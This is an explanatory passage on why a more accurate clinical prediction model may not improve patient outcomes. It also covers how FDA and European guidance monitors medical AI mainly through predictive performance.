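Chen and Oberst warn against adopting an updated model just because it is more accurate. In their simulation, one new model gave correct predictions for 62.5% of patients, and 48% of all patients survived. Another was correct for only 47.5%, but 71% of all patients survived. The more accurate model flagged the most obvious cases, where an alert made little difference, and missed many patients whom an alert would have helped much more.

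Zhang and colleagues' assumptions help to show when a gain in accuracy does imply better outcomes:

- The new model is right wherever the old one was, and in some further cases.
- Correct advice never leads to a worse outcome than incorrect advice.
- At least some of the corrected advice leads staff to a decision that helps.
- Staff follow the model's correct advice at least as often as before, and its remaining wrong advice no more often.

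The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the old model gives wrong advice about 100 patients in every 1,000, and staff follow it for half of them, which harms 50. The new model is wrong about only 60, but staff trust it more and follow 90% of its wrong advice, which harms 54. The benefit from correct advice may still outweigh the extra harm, but the hospital can't tell from the accuracy figures.

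Most updates also introduce some new mistakes, which the hospital has to weigh against the mistakes the update corrects. The conditions are most plausible for a narrow diagnostic tool, such as one that finds broken bones on X-rays, whose findings lead to a standard, effective treatment. They are least plausible for a general risk score when nobody has decided what staff should do about a high score.

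### What regulators ask for

Official guidance on monitoring medical AI has focused on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined American and European documents available in early 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles let developers describe some updates in advance, so that each one doesn't need new approval. They also call for monitoring after a product's release, but this monitoring seems to concern mostly predictive performance. The European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in the lifecycle of medicines recommends monitoring only predictive performance.

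As Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe them, neither approach would require a comparison with the earlier process. A hospital that judged its tools this way could keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the alert that saves lives. The researchers also worry that the American approach to updates could let bias from retraining go unnoticed.

Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale, which could presumably include patients' outcomes. But according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), a report by the Paragon Institute, a think tank, the agency describes this authority as limited and lacks the resources to expand such monitoring much. The report favours closer scrutiny of devices whose outputs may be inconsistent, but that wouldn't show whether patients are better off.

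FDA researchers have studied the problem. They made up half the team on Feng and colleagues' paper on monitoring, although the paper doesn't represent the agency's policy. For now, a buyer who wants to compare the tool with the earlier process will probably have to arrange the comparison. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise planning how to update a model before anyone starts using it. It makes sense to plan the baseline then too, while the hospital can still record outcomes that the tool hasn't influenced.
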